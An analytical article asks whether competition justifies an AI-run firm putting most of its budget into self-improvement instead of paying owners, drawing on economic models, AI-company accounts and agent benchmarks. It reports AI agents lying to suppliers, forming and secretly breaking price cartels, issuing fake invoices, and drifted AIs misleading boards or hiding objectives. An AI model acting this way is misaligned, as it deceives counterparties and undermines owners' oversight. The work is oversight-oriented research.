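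Amodei also expects competition to raise research budgets without using up all the profit. He compared the industry to a Cournot equilibrium, a model of a market with a few independent firms, in which each limits its output somewhat because producing more would lower the price. Cloud computing has three or four large suppliers, which make moderate profits. A market like that would leave a faithful firm with some profit to pay its owners.

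His account also includes an innocent explanation for an unusually high share. Companies order compute well before they know how much customers will want. If demand disappoints, the spare compute goes to research, and the share rises above the plan while the company loses money. The freight company could have such a year without any human or AI having decided to put 80% into the AI. Several such years in a row would be a reason to audit the forecasts.

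### What would push the share towards 100%

A faithful firm might spend well over half on self-improvement if each improvement led to further improvements. Epoch AI's formula already has increasing returns. With a power of 1, doubling both training and inference compute quadruples output. Epoch AI extends this to an imaginary economy in which AI systems make the chips they run on and reinvest everything, and growth there keeps accelerating.

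Even so, that economy does not do best by putting nearly everything into training, because somebody has to make the chips. Let *K* be the stock of chips, *T* the training done so far and *q* the fraction of chips used for training. With a power of 1, Epoch AI's equations are:

growth of *K* = (1 − *q*) × *K* × *T*

growth of *T* = *q* × *K*

With *K* and *T* both starting at 1, output becomes infinite after a finite time, at which point the model stops making sense. The constant split that reaches this point fastest puts a third of the chips into training. Putting in 80% takes about 50% longer. Other starting points and higher powers would change the best split, but the example shows that a firm can reinvest everything it earns during explosive growth and still have a modest self-investment share.

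Returns to extra research compute can also diminish even while AI speeds up research. In Gan's model, AI makes research ten times as fast at the end of the race as at the beginning. Yet cutting research from 50% of compute to 25% lengthens the race only from 18 months to about 22. How much those four months matter depends on what the winner gets.

This makes the prize the more powerful influence. In the stripped-down contest, let a firm's chance of winning be proportional to *R*^*k* instead of *R*, so that a higher *k* makes small leads more decisive. The best share becomes *m* / (1 + *m*), where *m* = *k*(*n* − 1) / *n*:

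| *k* | Two firms | Four firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 43% | 47% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 64% |
| 4 | 67% | 75% | 78% |
| 8 | 80% | 86% | 88% |

With two firms, an 80% share requires *k* to be 8. A firm that spent 10% more on speed than its rival would then win 68% of the time, compared with 52% when *k* is 1. The AI-run freight company would have to show that its customers leave a slightly slower carrier about that readily. In this table, raising *k* increases the share more than adding rivals does.

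A race to build the first AGI might be that decisive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models one in which the second firm to arrive has no chance of controlling the technology. Any chance of control is better than none, so under some conditions firms invest as fast as they can even though they expect a net loss. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region" and argues that sharing the prize would shrink it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to flat out. Under certain conditions on how the firms discount the future, racing flat out forever is the only equilibrium. But the paper also describes equilibria in which firms that are level in the race both pause while their AI is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle.

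*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines whether an early lead lasts. It simulates two competing economies, one with better AI than the other, under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some simulations the follower catches up as technology spreads, but in others even a modest lead grows until the follower can't compete. A lead can grow because the AI improves itself, because widespread use of the AI generates data to learn from, or because the leader's profits pay for more hardware. The last two depend on having customers, so a firm that wanted a lasting lead might do better to buy more trucks. A winner-takes-all race therefore doesn't automatically justify spending everything on the AI.

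Finally, a firm must be able to fund its spending on improvement. If each dollar it spends on service brings in *g* dollars, revenue covers its budget only if the share for improvement is at most 1 − 1/*g*. In Amodei's example *g* is 3, so a company could put up to 67% of its compute into training without making a loss. At 80%, it would lose $40 billion a year, assuming the better models did not raise its prices. Investors who expected a large enough payoff could cover that loss for years, and the limit that Amodei's argument depends on would then not apply.

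Ordinary freight companies have much lower margins than those. A carrier that earns $1.25 for every dollar it spends on trucks, warehouses and deliveries can spend at most 20% of its budget on AI from its own revenue. To spend 80%, the freight company must be earning about $5 for every dollar of those costs, drawing on savings, or getting money for its AI from outside the company.

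## What AI companies under human management spend

The companies that build the leading AI models are the closest real comparison for the freight company. They compete with one another, they can invest in their own models, and people still decide their budgets. In theory, the benchmark share for such companies is near half. If they actually spent 80% or 90%, the freight company's board would have much less reason to worry about its figure.

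### Three companies' accounts

Epoch AI has broken down spending at three AI companies with enough public data: Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. "Research compute" means computing for training and experiments.

| Company and period | Research compute | All expenses | Research compute as a share of expenses | Research compute relative to revenue |
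|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 9,700 | 42% | 0.9 times |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 142 | 314 | 45% | 2.7 times |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 312 | 59% | 6.8 times |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are more reliable because both companies had to publish detailed accounts to go public in January 2026. But these accounts cover only nine and six months, respectively, and one big training run could change the share a lot over such a short period.

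Anthropic was still private, so Epoch AI estimated the company's spending from reports by the news site The Information. In December 2025, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Adding the two gives expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information put spending on training at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI took to be all of the spending on research compute. The Information also reported a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative".

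Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, and later figures suggest that this total is about right. Sacra, which researches companies for investors, puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $4.4 billion for the first nine months. That leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is plausible because the bill reached about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These figures don't show how much of the total went to research.

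### Counting the researchers

The self-investment share should also include the salaries of the people who improve a company's models. None of the three breakdowns separates these people from sales staff or lawyers. Counting no salaries gives a low estimate, and counting all of them gives a high one.

| Company | Research compute only, share of expenses | Research compute and all staff, share of expenses | Research compute as a share of all compute |
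|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 42% | 72% | 60% |
| MiniMax | 45% | 61% | 79% |
| Z.ai | 59% | 82% | 95% |

Anthropic's 72% is too high even as an upper estimate, because Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. All these figures also include safety research, which the self-investment share leaves out. This makes little difference at Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the same was true in 2025, excluding safety work would lower the 42% to about 40%.

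The high estimates may be the fairer comparison for an AI-run firm, because it would use AI systems in place of most researchers and so pay for research through its compute bill. If Z.ai replaced its whole staff with AI research systems at the same cost, it would spend 82% of its money on self-improvement. That is slightly more than the freight company spends, but the freight company also has to buy trucks, and Z.ai does not.

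The last column shows how easily the freight company's AI could mislead its board. It could truthfully say, "Z.ai puts in 95%, and we put in only 80%," but the 95% is a share of compute and the 80% is a share of money. Z.ai spent only 59% of its money on research compute.

### How the share changes as a company grows

Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $7 billion compute budget, or about 71%, on research in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The analysis also puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure, which implies about $17 billion in 2025, including about $8 billion for research. OpenAI's research spending therefore rose by more than half from 2024 to 2025, while research's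 share of compute spending fell.

Research compute was a much smaller share of OpenAI's total costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025, from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Research compute, which excludes salaries, would then be about a quarter of costs. This estimate combines figures from different sources, so it could be off by several percentage points.

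A race may determine how much a firm needs to spend on research without determining what share of its spending goes to research. Suppose every competitor needs $5 billion of research compute a year to keep up. If a company also spends $2 billion serving customers, its research share is 71%. If its customers multiply and serving them costs $20 billion, the share drops to 20%, even though competition is just as strong. A freight company with an established business should therefore have a lower research share than a start-up in the same race.

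Anthropic's compute spending has also fallen relative to its revenue. The next table combines Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 with compute figures from Sacra and revenue figures from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The first-quarter figures are calculated from the later ones. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute relative to revenue |
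|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 151% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 71% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, against revenue of about $16.3 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports from the company's October prospectus for selling shares to the public that most of this spending went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third to serving customers. Research compute therefore fell from about 91% of revenue in 2025 to between 27% and 55%.

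But there is no sign that research's share of Anthropic's compute fell. It was about 60% in 2025 and more than half in early 2026, and may have risen to over two thirds. The trend at OpenAI may therefore not be general.

For the third quarter, Sacra gives only a total for compute and infrastructure, and warns that it covers more than serving customers. Anthropic attributes the rise from 48% to 58% of revenue mainly to the price of compute. It bought about $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than under its long-term ones. Higher prices can raise a firm's self-investment share, measured in money, without giving it more computing power, so a board that sees the share jump should check the price per chip before it suspects the AI.

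### Who pays for the gap

Z.ai's sales covered only about 9% of its expenses. It earned roughly $3 for every dollar of compute it used to serve customers. As in Amodei's example, revenue at that rate can cover total compute spending only if research takes at most 67% of it. Z.ai's research took 95%, and it also had to pay staff, so it needed money from sources other than its customers.

Rivalry can explain why Z.ai wanted to spend so much, but Z.ai could do so only because investors were willing to fund a young company with few sales. Outside money matters to the largest companies too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the biggest AI developers plan to build infrastructure costing far more than their current profits. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan's report on the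 amended prospectus. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take about 13 years to bring in that much revenue.

A company with access to this money doesn't have to spend it at once. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. But a drifted firm that wanted only to grow might also save cash for later, so the savings don't prove faithfulness.

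Anthropic's owners should not expect regular payouts either. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus includes the heading "There Will Be No Dividends." A human-run company in this race can pay its owners nothing without anyone taking this as a sign that its managers are rebelling. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for existing shareholders to sell some of their shares in the offering, so they can get money from new investors without taking any from the company. If the freight company's owners can sell their shares at a good price, the lack of payouts is less worrying for them too.

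Anthropic could probably afford a small dividend. In the third quarter it had an adjusted operating profit of about $2.6 billion, or 15% of revenue, after paying for its research. The adjustment leaves out share-based pay and about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. With those included, the company made an operating loss of $567 million. A board assessing whether competition leaves any profit for the owners could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure it uses.

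### What Anthropic tells investors about its rivals

According to Mowshowitz's summary of the October prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. He writes that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The company's own wording may be more cautious.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic on the dangers of relying on AI for research. Claude models already do much of the company's coding and a growing share of its research, including safety research. The company warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. Its models have also become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". If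 so, heavy self-investment could make drift more likely and harder to detect, even if competition was the original reason for the spending.

According to Hunt (2026), Anthropic also warned in the November amendment that future models may soon reach its threshold for recursive self-improvement, although its current models have not. Hunt's article, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, is a short news item based on TechCrunch's reporting.

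These statements give the competitive explanation only modest support. Companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a company raising money has a reason to present its largest expense as unavoidable. But investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company's claims there are more credible than the same claims from the freight company's AI, which may have little to fear from a lawsuit.

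Anthropic has used a similar argument about its safety rules. When it overhauled them, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). The company called the overhaul a pragmatic response to political and competitive changes and denied giving in to market pressure. Fortune judged that the new rules left Anthropic significantly less constrained. This suggests that competition can change what a human-run company is willing to do, but it doesn't show how much more the company spends as a result.

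Anthropic's prices are more direct evidence of competition. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. That reduction is noticeable, but it is far from using up the money a company could pay its owners.

SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, rents some of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's AI division was probably fifth in compute among leading developers at the end of 2025. Renting compute to rivals would be very strange if survival required every competitor to put all available compute into its own models. It makes more sense for a company that is behind and can earn more from its chips by renting them out. The freight company's AI should be able to explain why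 it doesn't have a similar option.

### How far the comparison can go

Because all these companies are racing each other, their accounts can't show how much they would invest without rivals. Without a race, Anthropic's 42% might be 40%, or it might be 10%. Finding out would require figures from a similar AI company that faces no competition, or from the same companies before and after a joint limit on the pace of development. The companies also aren't independent examples, because they use similar methods and often buy from the same suppliers. Their shares could be close for reasons that have little to do with how hard they compete.

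Four companies are also too few to estimate the likelihood ratio reliably. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai are all faithful, and none has a self-investment share above 80%. That would be compatible with either 5% or 53% of faithful firms in a race having shares above 80%, because even at 53%, four firms chosen at random would all have shares below 80% about 5% of the time. Suppose also that 95% of drifted firms have shares above 80%. If 53% of faithful firms do too, the likelihood ratio is about 1.8, and a share above 80% would raise a board's estimate of drift from 10% to 17%. If only 5% of faithful firms do, the ratio is 19, and the estimate would rise to 68%.

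Counting all of Z.ai's salaries would put the company above the line. The rate among faithful firms could then be as high as 75%, and the ratio as low as 1.3. The conclusion depends heavily on how many employees at this one small company work on its models.

Some of the most important competitors are missing from the data. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to much larger companies, and Epoch AI is unsure how much of their parents' compute they use. It estimates that DeepMind uses the equivalent of about 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Even with perfect data, the share would depend on what counts as part of the company. A lab that does nothing but research has a share close to 100% on its own, but its parent may have a small one. An AI-run freight company could likewise make its share look low by counting itself as part of a larger group.

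AI-run firms might also have good reasons to spend more on research than human-run firms do. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, the progress from one more unit of compute is proportional to (labour / research compute)^0.55, where labour includes work by people and by AI. If AI doubles the research work a company can do, extra compute becomes about 46% more useful, because there are more ideas to test. It remains more useful than before until the company has also doubled its research compute. A faithful firm with no rivals would have the same reason to buy more, provided compute costs the same and progress is still worth as much. Human-run companies' accounts from 2025 may therefore understate the benchmark for a firm whose researchers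 are all AI.

Even so, research compute shares of 42% to 59% only weakly support an AI-run firm's decision to spend 90% of its money on improving itself. They suggest that a share near half is normal among competing companies. To justify the other 30 or 40 percentage points, the firm would need a specific reason that its board can check, such as research costs that have moved from salaries to compute, a temporary lack of customers, or investors who knowingly agreed to fund the spending.

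Human management also doesn't guarantee that a company is faithful, and Anthropic shows that faithfulness can be hard even to define. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A special share will give a company organised by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, but no claim on the profits. A separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Heavy research spending could serve the stated purpose, the shareholders' hope of future profits or the founders' own ambitions, and it would look the same in the accounts in each case.

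## How human managers and AI agents use money under competition

The freight company's AI says it can't pay the owners because its rivals are too strong. Much of the research on human managers suggests instead that they keep their owners' money when rivals are too weak to punish them for it. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have measured competition in different ways.

### Managers with spare cash

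*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines free cash flow as the money left after a firm funds every project that is worth more than it costs. In the earlier example with $100 million to spend and 10% interest, only $80 million of the freight company's AI projects were worth funding. The other $20 million is free cash flow, and the owners do best if they receive it. Jensen argued that managers often keep this money and expand the firm past its best size, because growth gives them more resources to control and their pay tends to rise with sales.

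His main example was the American oil industry. Rising prices after 1973 brought the oil companies a lot of cash, and they kept drilling even though their customers were cutting back. Jensen cites estimates that a dollar spent on exploration and development in the early 1980s bought reserves worth roughly 60 to 90 cents. At those rates, the freight company's last $20 million would buy something worth $12 million to $18 million.

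Jensen expected competition to limit this kind of waste, since it raises a firm's costs above its rivals'. But he thought the limit was weaker in new activities and in those that earn unusually high returns. The freight company could be in both groups. To fund an 80% share from its own revenue, it would need very high margins, which rivals competing on price would soon reduce. The AI's excuse holds up only if carriers compete mainly on the quality of their AI, or if the money comes from investors or savings instead of customers.

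Jensen's main remedy was debt, which he presented as a substitute for dividends. If a company borrows $100 million and passes it to its owners, the managers must repay the lenders out of future cash or face bankruptcy. A promised dividend is weaker because managers can cancel it. He thought this control mattered less for fast-growing firms with many good projects, because they have to keep asking investors for money and investors can inspect their plans each time. Young AI developers are in that position, unlike an old freight company with loyal customers.

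A missing payout is also more unusual at a long-established carrier than at a start-up. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a review of how Jensen changed this field, notes that firms at the stage of life when they distribute cash dominate public stock markets by both value and earnings.

### Do rivals make firms pay out more?

Weak pressure on managers could lower payouts or raise them. *The Effects of Corporate Governance and Product Market Competition on Payout Policy* (Pan, Lee and Huang, 2020) describes two models from earlier research. In the "outcome" model, pressure forces managers to give up cash, so payouts are higher where the pressure is stronger. In the "substitute" model, managers who face little pressure pay dividends to earn investors' trust, because they will want to raise money again. The paper also cites a finding that managers who are hard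 to remove are more likely to pay high dividends. A drifted AI might likewise pay its owners enough to keep them from asking questions.

In *Corporate Payout Policy and Product Market Competition* (2007), Grullon and Michaely found that US firms in less competitive industries paid out less to shareholders, which supports the outcome model. Studies like theirs usually measure competition by concentration, often with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of the firms in an industry. Ten firms of equal size have an index of 0.1. If one of the ten has 55% of the market and the others have 5% each, the index is about 0.33.

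Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in 2,714 US firms outside finance and utilities, using 18,821 yearly observations from 1990 to 2009. They counted share buybacks as well as dividends, and measured both against the previous year's assets or sales. After accounting for competition, they found little separate connection between shareholders' formal protections and payouts. But among firms in concentrated industries, those with plenty of cash earnings paid out more, as the substitute model predicts. Those that had trouble raising outside money, which the study identified by their missing or poor credit ratings, paid out less.

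Pham, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate payout policy*, also found that competition raised payouts, this time in Australia. They used a trade agreement to test whether competition was the cause. The test matters because competitive and concentrated industries differ in many other ways, such as the age of their firms and how much equipment they need.

Other studies found the opposite. Booth and Zhou (2015), in *Market power and dividend policy*, measured market power in three ways, including concentration and competition from imports, and found that it raised dividends. They attributed this to lower business risk, since a firm with safe income can promise a dividend more confidently. *Are Dividends an Outcome of or a Substitute for External Corporate Governance?* (2018) examined firms in six large economies and found lower dividends in more competitive industries.

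In *Product Market Threats, Payouts, and Financial Flexibility*, Hoberg, Phillips and Prabhala (2014) measured how much rivals were changing their products, based on the words firms use to describe what they sell. The measure, called fluidity, compares a firm's vocabulary with the words whose use has changed most among other firms. Suppose the only words that change are "warehouse", which 30 more firms start using, and "driverless", which 40 more start using. A carrier that describes itself with just those two words scores 0.99 out of 1, and one that mentions only diesel trucks scores 0. Firms with higher fluidity were less likely to pay dividends or buy back shares. They also held more cash, especially if they had poor access to financial markets.

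This result and Grullon and Michaely's can both be true, because a market can have many firms and little change, or few firms and constant change. Suppose 50 carriers haul gravel in much the same trucks as ten years ago. They have few uses for spare cash, and any carrier that wastes it will lose contracts to cheaper ones, so they pay it out to shareholders. A market with only two makers of delivery drones is very concentrated, but either firm might have to redesign its product next month, when lenders are nervous, so both keep their cash. This doesn't explain Booth and Zhou's result, because they also measured competition by concentration, so there is still a disagreement about markets that change slowly.

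An AI that blames competition for a missing payout should therefore say what kind of competition it means. Having many rivals is a weak excuse, because several studies link it to higher payouts. Rapid change in rivals' products is a better one, particularly if outside money is expensive. But the threatened firms that Hoberg and colleagues studied held more cash, which a firm can use in a bad year or give to its owners later. The freight company has instead put its money into AI and can't easily get it back. The cash finding can help explain why the owners received almost nothing, but it is much less help in explaining the 80%.

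*Product Market Competition and Corporate Investment* comes closer to explaining AI-run firms' high spending on self-improvement. Firms in competitive industries invested more in both capital and research than firms in concentrated ones, even after the study controlled for imports and corporate governance. The paper's interpretation is that the need to survive and escape competition drives investment more strongly than a dominant firm's wish to protect its profits. But capital spending includes assets such as trucks, so the finding supports high investment in general more than it supports putting nearly all of it into AI.

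### When managers become harder to remove

State takeover laws give cleaner evidence about managers' behaviour. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed business combination laws, which made hostile takeovers harder and so made managers' jobs safer. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2010) compared firms before and after these laws, using firms in other states as a control. They found that operating performance dropped significantly in uncompetitive industries, but found no significant effect in competitive ones. Share prices followed the same pattern when newspapers first reported the laws.

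In the uncompetitive industries, wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose after anti-takeover laws passed. This fits what economists call the quiet life, in which managers avoid hard bargaining and unpopular cuts. The protected managers don't seem to have expanded their firms for the sake of size. Bertrand and Mullainathan had reached a similar conclusion in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), which found that firms closed fewer old plants after such laws passed but also opened fewer new ones.

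This makes heavy investment harder to use as a warning sign. Jensen's oil companies spent too much on growth, but many of the managers who gained protection from takeovers seem to have relaxed instead. An AI has no obvious reason to want an easy working life, so one whose goals have drifted might behave more like the oil companies. It might also be lax, for example by renewing an overpriced contract every year because nobody checks it.

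Pan and colleagues cite research suggesting that managers in competitive industries work harder because they could lose their jobs if their firm fails. A drifted AI that wants to grow has just as much reason to keep the firm alive. Competition would hurt the firm if the AI spent money on something like drilling dry wells, but not if it built better AI that won customers. Competition can therefore remove AI systems that waste money while leaving those that invest it well for their own ends. Separately, racing firms may check their AI systems less often, so a fierce market could reduce waste and increase drift at the same time.

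### How people spend in laboratory contests

Experiments can change the amount of competition and hold everything else fixed. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues had participants run simulated firms and pay for research that could move a firm's technology up one step. The researchers increased competition by reducing the profit that firms at the same technology level could earn. These firms then invested more in research, while firms that were behind invested less, especially when the game was short. Both results match the theory behind the inverted U.

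The participants paid for research out of their own earnings, so they had to choose between improving their firm and keeping the money. This choice is similar to the freight company's, and the experiment gives causal evidence that competition can raise research spending without any drift. But each participant was both owner and manager, so the experiment couldn't show what a manager does with someone else's money.

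People also tend to spend too much in contests. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments, mostly based on the Tullock contest. In the median experiment, participants spent 72% more than they would in equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own spending. If the two firms in the earlier freight contest overspent by 72%, each would spend $43 million, or 86% of its revenue, and its owners would get $7 million instead of $25 million. With five firms, each would spend $27.5 million, which is more than its $20 million in revenue.

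Some of this probably comes from a taste for winning. In another experiment by Sheremeta, published in 2010, about 40% of participants spent money to win a prize that was worth nothing. Error also seems to explain some of it. *Bounded Rationality and Group Size in Tullock Contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) found that people in smaller groups were more likely to change their spending in a direction that raised their earnings. A manager in a crowded market may therefore find it harder to learn that spending less would earn more.

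A faithful firm could therefore have a high self-investment share because its managers overspend in contests. The benchmark share from equilibrium models would then be too low for firms run by people, but it is unknown whether it would also be too low for AI-run firms. Language models could overspend in the same way because they learn from human writing, or they might calculate more accurately how much to spend.

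### AI agents running simulated shops

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) gave AI agents a simulated vending machine business where they had to order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in what the paper calls a "meltdown" loop. Because results varied so much between runs, one agent's odd spending could easily be a mistake.

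Its successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and scores agents on their final bank balance. An agent that keeps every dollar is pursuing the goal it was given, so its savings are not evidence of drift. The Arena is a competitive version in which several agents run machines at the same location. The table shows average final balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each model ran the solo business six times, starting with $500, and the three then competed in four Arena games.

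| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models did worse against rivals than alone, but the weakest still finished with about 16 times the starting money used in the solo runs. In this small market, an owner could still have taken out plenty of money despite the competition. Four games are too few to measure the effect precisely. The agents also couldn't buy better versions of themselves, so they never faced the kind of race that the freight company's AI describes.

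Comparing the models' fees with their earnings gives a rough idea of what better AI might be worth to such a business. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol cost $104 in fees. GPT-6 Astra made $15,515 on its own but cost $810. If an owner had to pay these fees out of the balance, Astra would bring in $1,087 more than Sol for an extra $706 in fees. Opus 5.5 cost $476 and made much less than Sol. Paying for more expensive AI could therefore raise or lower the owner's profit. An agent would have to make a similar calculation before spending money on improving itself.

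Competition does not explain all of the agents' misconduct. All three models lied to suppliers, and Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose. On day 200 of a solo run, with no rival vending machine, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, lowered them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged the lower prices. The goal of making as much money as possible was apparently enough to lead it to lie.

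Some agents also tried to weaken competition. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. In one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarising a TechCrunch report, says that Opus 5 broke such agreements 11 times and once kept a rival from finding out for a week. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 simulations the company ran internally. Opus 5.5, by contrast, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

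So a board can't assume that the competition its AI describes is real. If the freight companies' AI systems had secretly agreed on prices, each company might be earning profits that competition would otherwise have eliminated. The AI could truthfully report that its company has many rivals and still have no good reason to withhold those profits from the owners.

Opus 5 also went into wholesale without being asked. According to TechFeed, it offered rival operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer dependent on it for supplies. This resembles the expansion that worried Jensen, but both models were trying to earn as much as possible, and wholesaling may have been a sensible way to do it. Unrequested growth is weak evidence that an agent has abandoned its owner's goal, particularly when that goal has no limit.

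Agents that behave well may earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. But GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs reports never lied, had the highest average of the models in the September comparison. These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so the results can't show how honesty affects earnings.

It is also unclear how well any of this predicts behaviour with real money. Anthropic's own tests had found that Opus 5 was deceptive less often than the company's other recent models. TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replied that nobody has shown that a model can distinguish a simulation from the real world as reliably as a person can distinguish a video game from life.

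### What agents do with real money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour test in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. One sent strangers $12,431 of invoices for work it had never done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided them. The agents used about $2,800 of computing to run their models and spent $360 on everything else, so AI made up about 89% of the total. This share is higher than the freight company's 80%, but it consisted of running costs, not self-investment.

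Almost every agent spent most of its time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break. This may be because waiting costs very little, while every step an agent takes costs money. That is a simpler explanation than the quiet life.

The scoring rule probably also mattered in Andon Labs' trial of 15 real businesses. In the individual results Andon Labs published, Anthropic's model made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 per business, while Google's made one sale and lost an average of $256. Faisal reports that OpenAI's model, which came first without selling anything, spent only $65 per business on advertising. Over 77 hours, a manager judged on profit has little reason to invest in anything. If the freight company's board judged its AI on the same timescale, even an AI with a goal of growing might keep its self-investment share low.

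### Training models to win

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied how competition for customers changes the model itself. El and Zou had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products. Another model played the customers and chose between competing pitches. They then trained the models on the winning pitches, and in one version also on the customers' comments. In the result they highlight, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. In a simulated election, votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

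El and Zou's study supports the idea that competition can cause drift as well as provide an excuse for it. An AI-run firm that keeps retraining its systems on whatever wins customers could unintentionally change how those systems behave. But the study compared models before and after training without varying the amount of competition, so training a monopolist's model on sales alone might make it just as deceptive. The models were also far weaker than the ones that run businesses in 2026, and the study measured what they said to customers, not how they spent money.

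In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (*Strategy Science*, 2024), Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim used material from a start-up accelerator and a business competition. They found that language models could write and judge strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. This makes it more plausible that an AI could choose a sensible investment plan for a firm. But writing a convincing plan is much easier than sticking to it for years with an owner's money, and no owner's money was at stake in the comparison.

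### An experiment that would test the excuse

None of these experiments lets an agent divide a budget between its own improvement and its owner's payout while researchers vary the competition. Researchers could run such an experiment by adapting a business simulation such as Vending-Bench. Each simulated quarter, the agent would divide its money between inventory, upgrades to itself, savings and an irreversible payment to its owner. The upgrades would have to be real, such as a stronger model, more computing time for each decision or extra training on the firm's own records.

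The researchers would give some agents no rivals, some one rival and some four. They would also vary how quickly customers leave a slightly worse firm and whether the agent can borrow, since the studies of human firms suggest both matter. Within each market, half the agents would have the owner's goal, including how soon the owner wants the money, and the other half would try to make the firm as large as possible. Each game would have a 5% chance of ending every quarter and would last 20 quarters on average, so agents couldn't plan to pay everything out on the last day.

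To find the benchmark share, the researchers would first run firms that each invest a fixed share in upgrades, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The best share for the owner depends on what rivals do, so the researchers would have to repeat the runs against rivals that behave differently. They could then see whether faithful agents move towards the benchmark as rivals are added, and whether those agents still pay their owners once they reach it.

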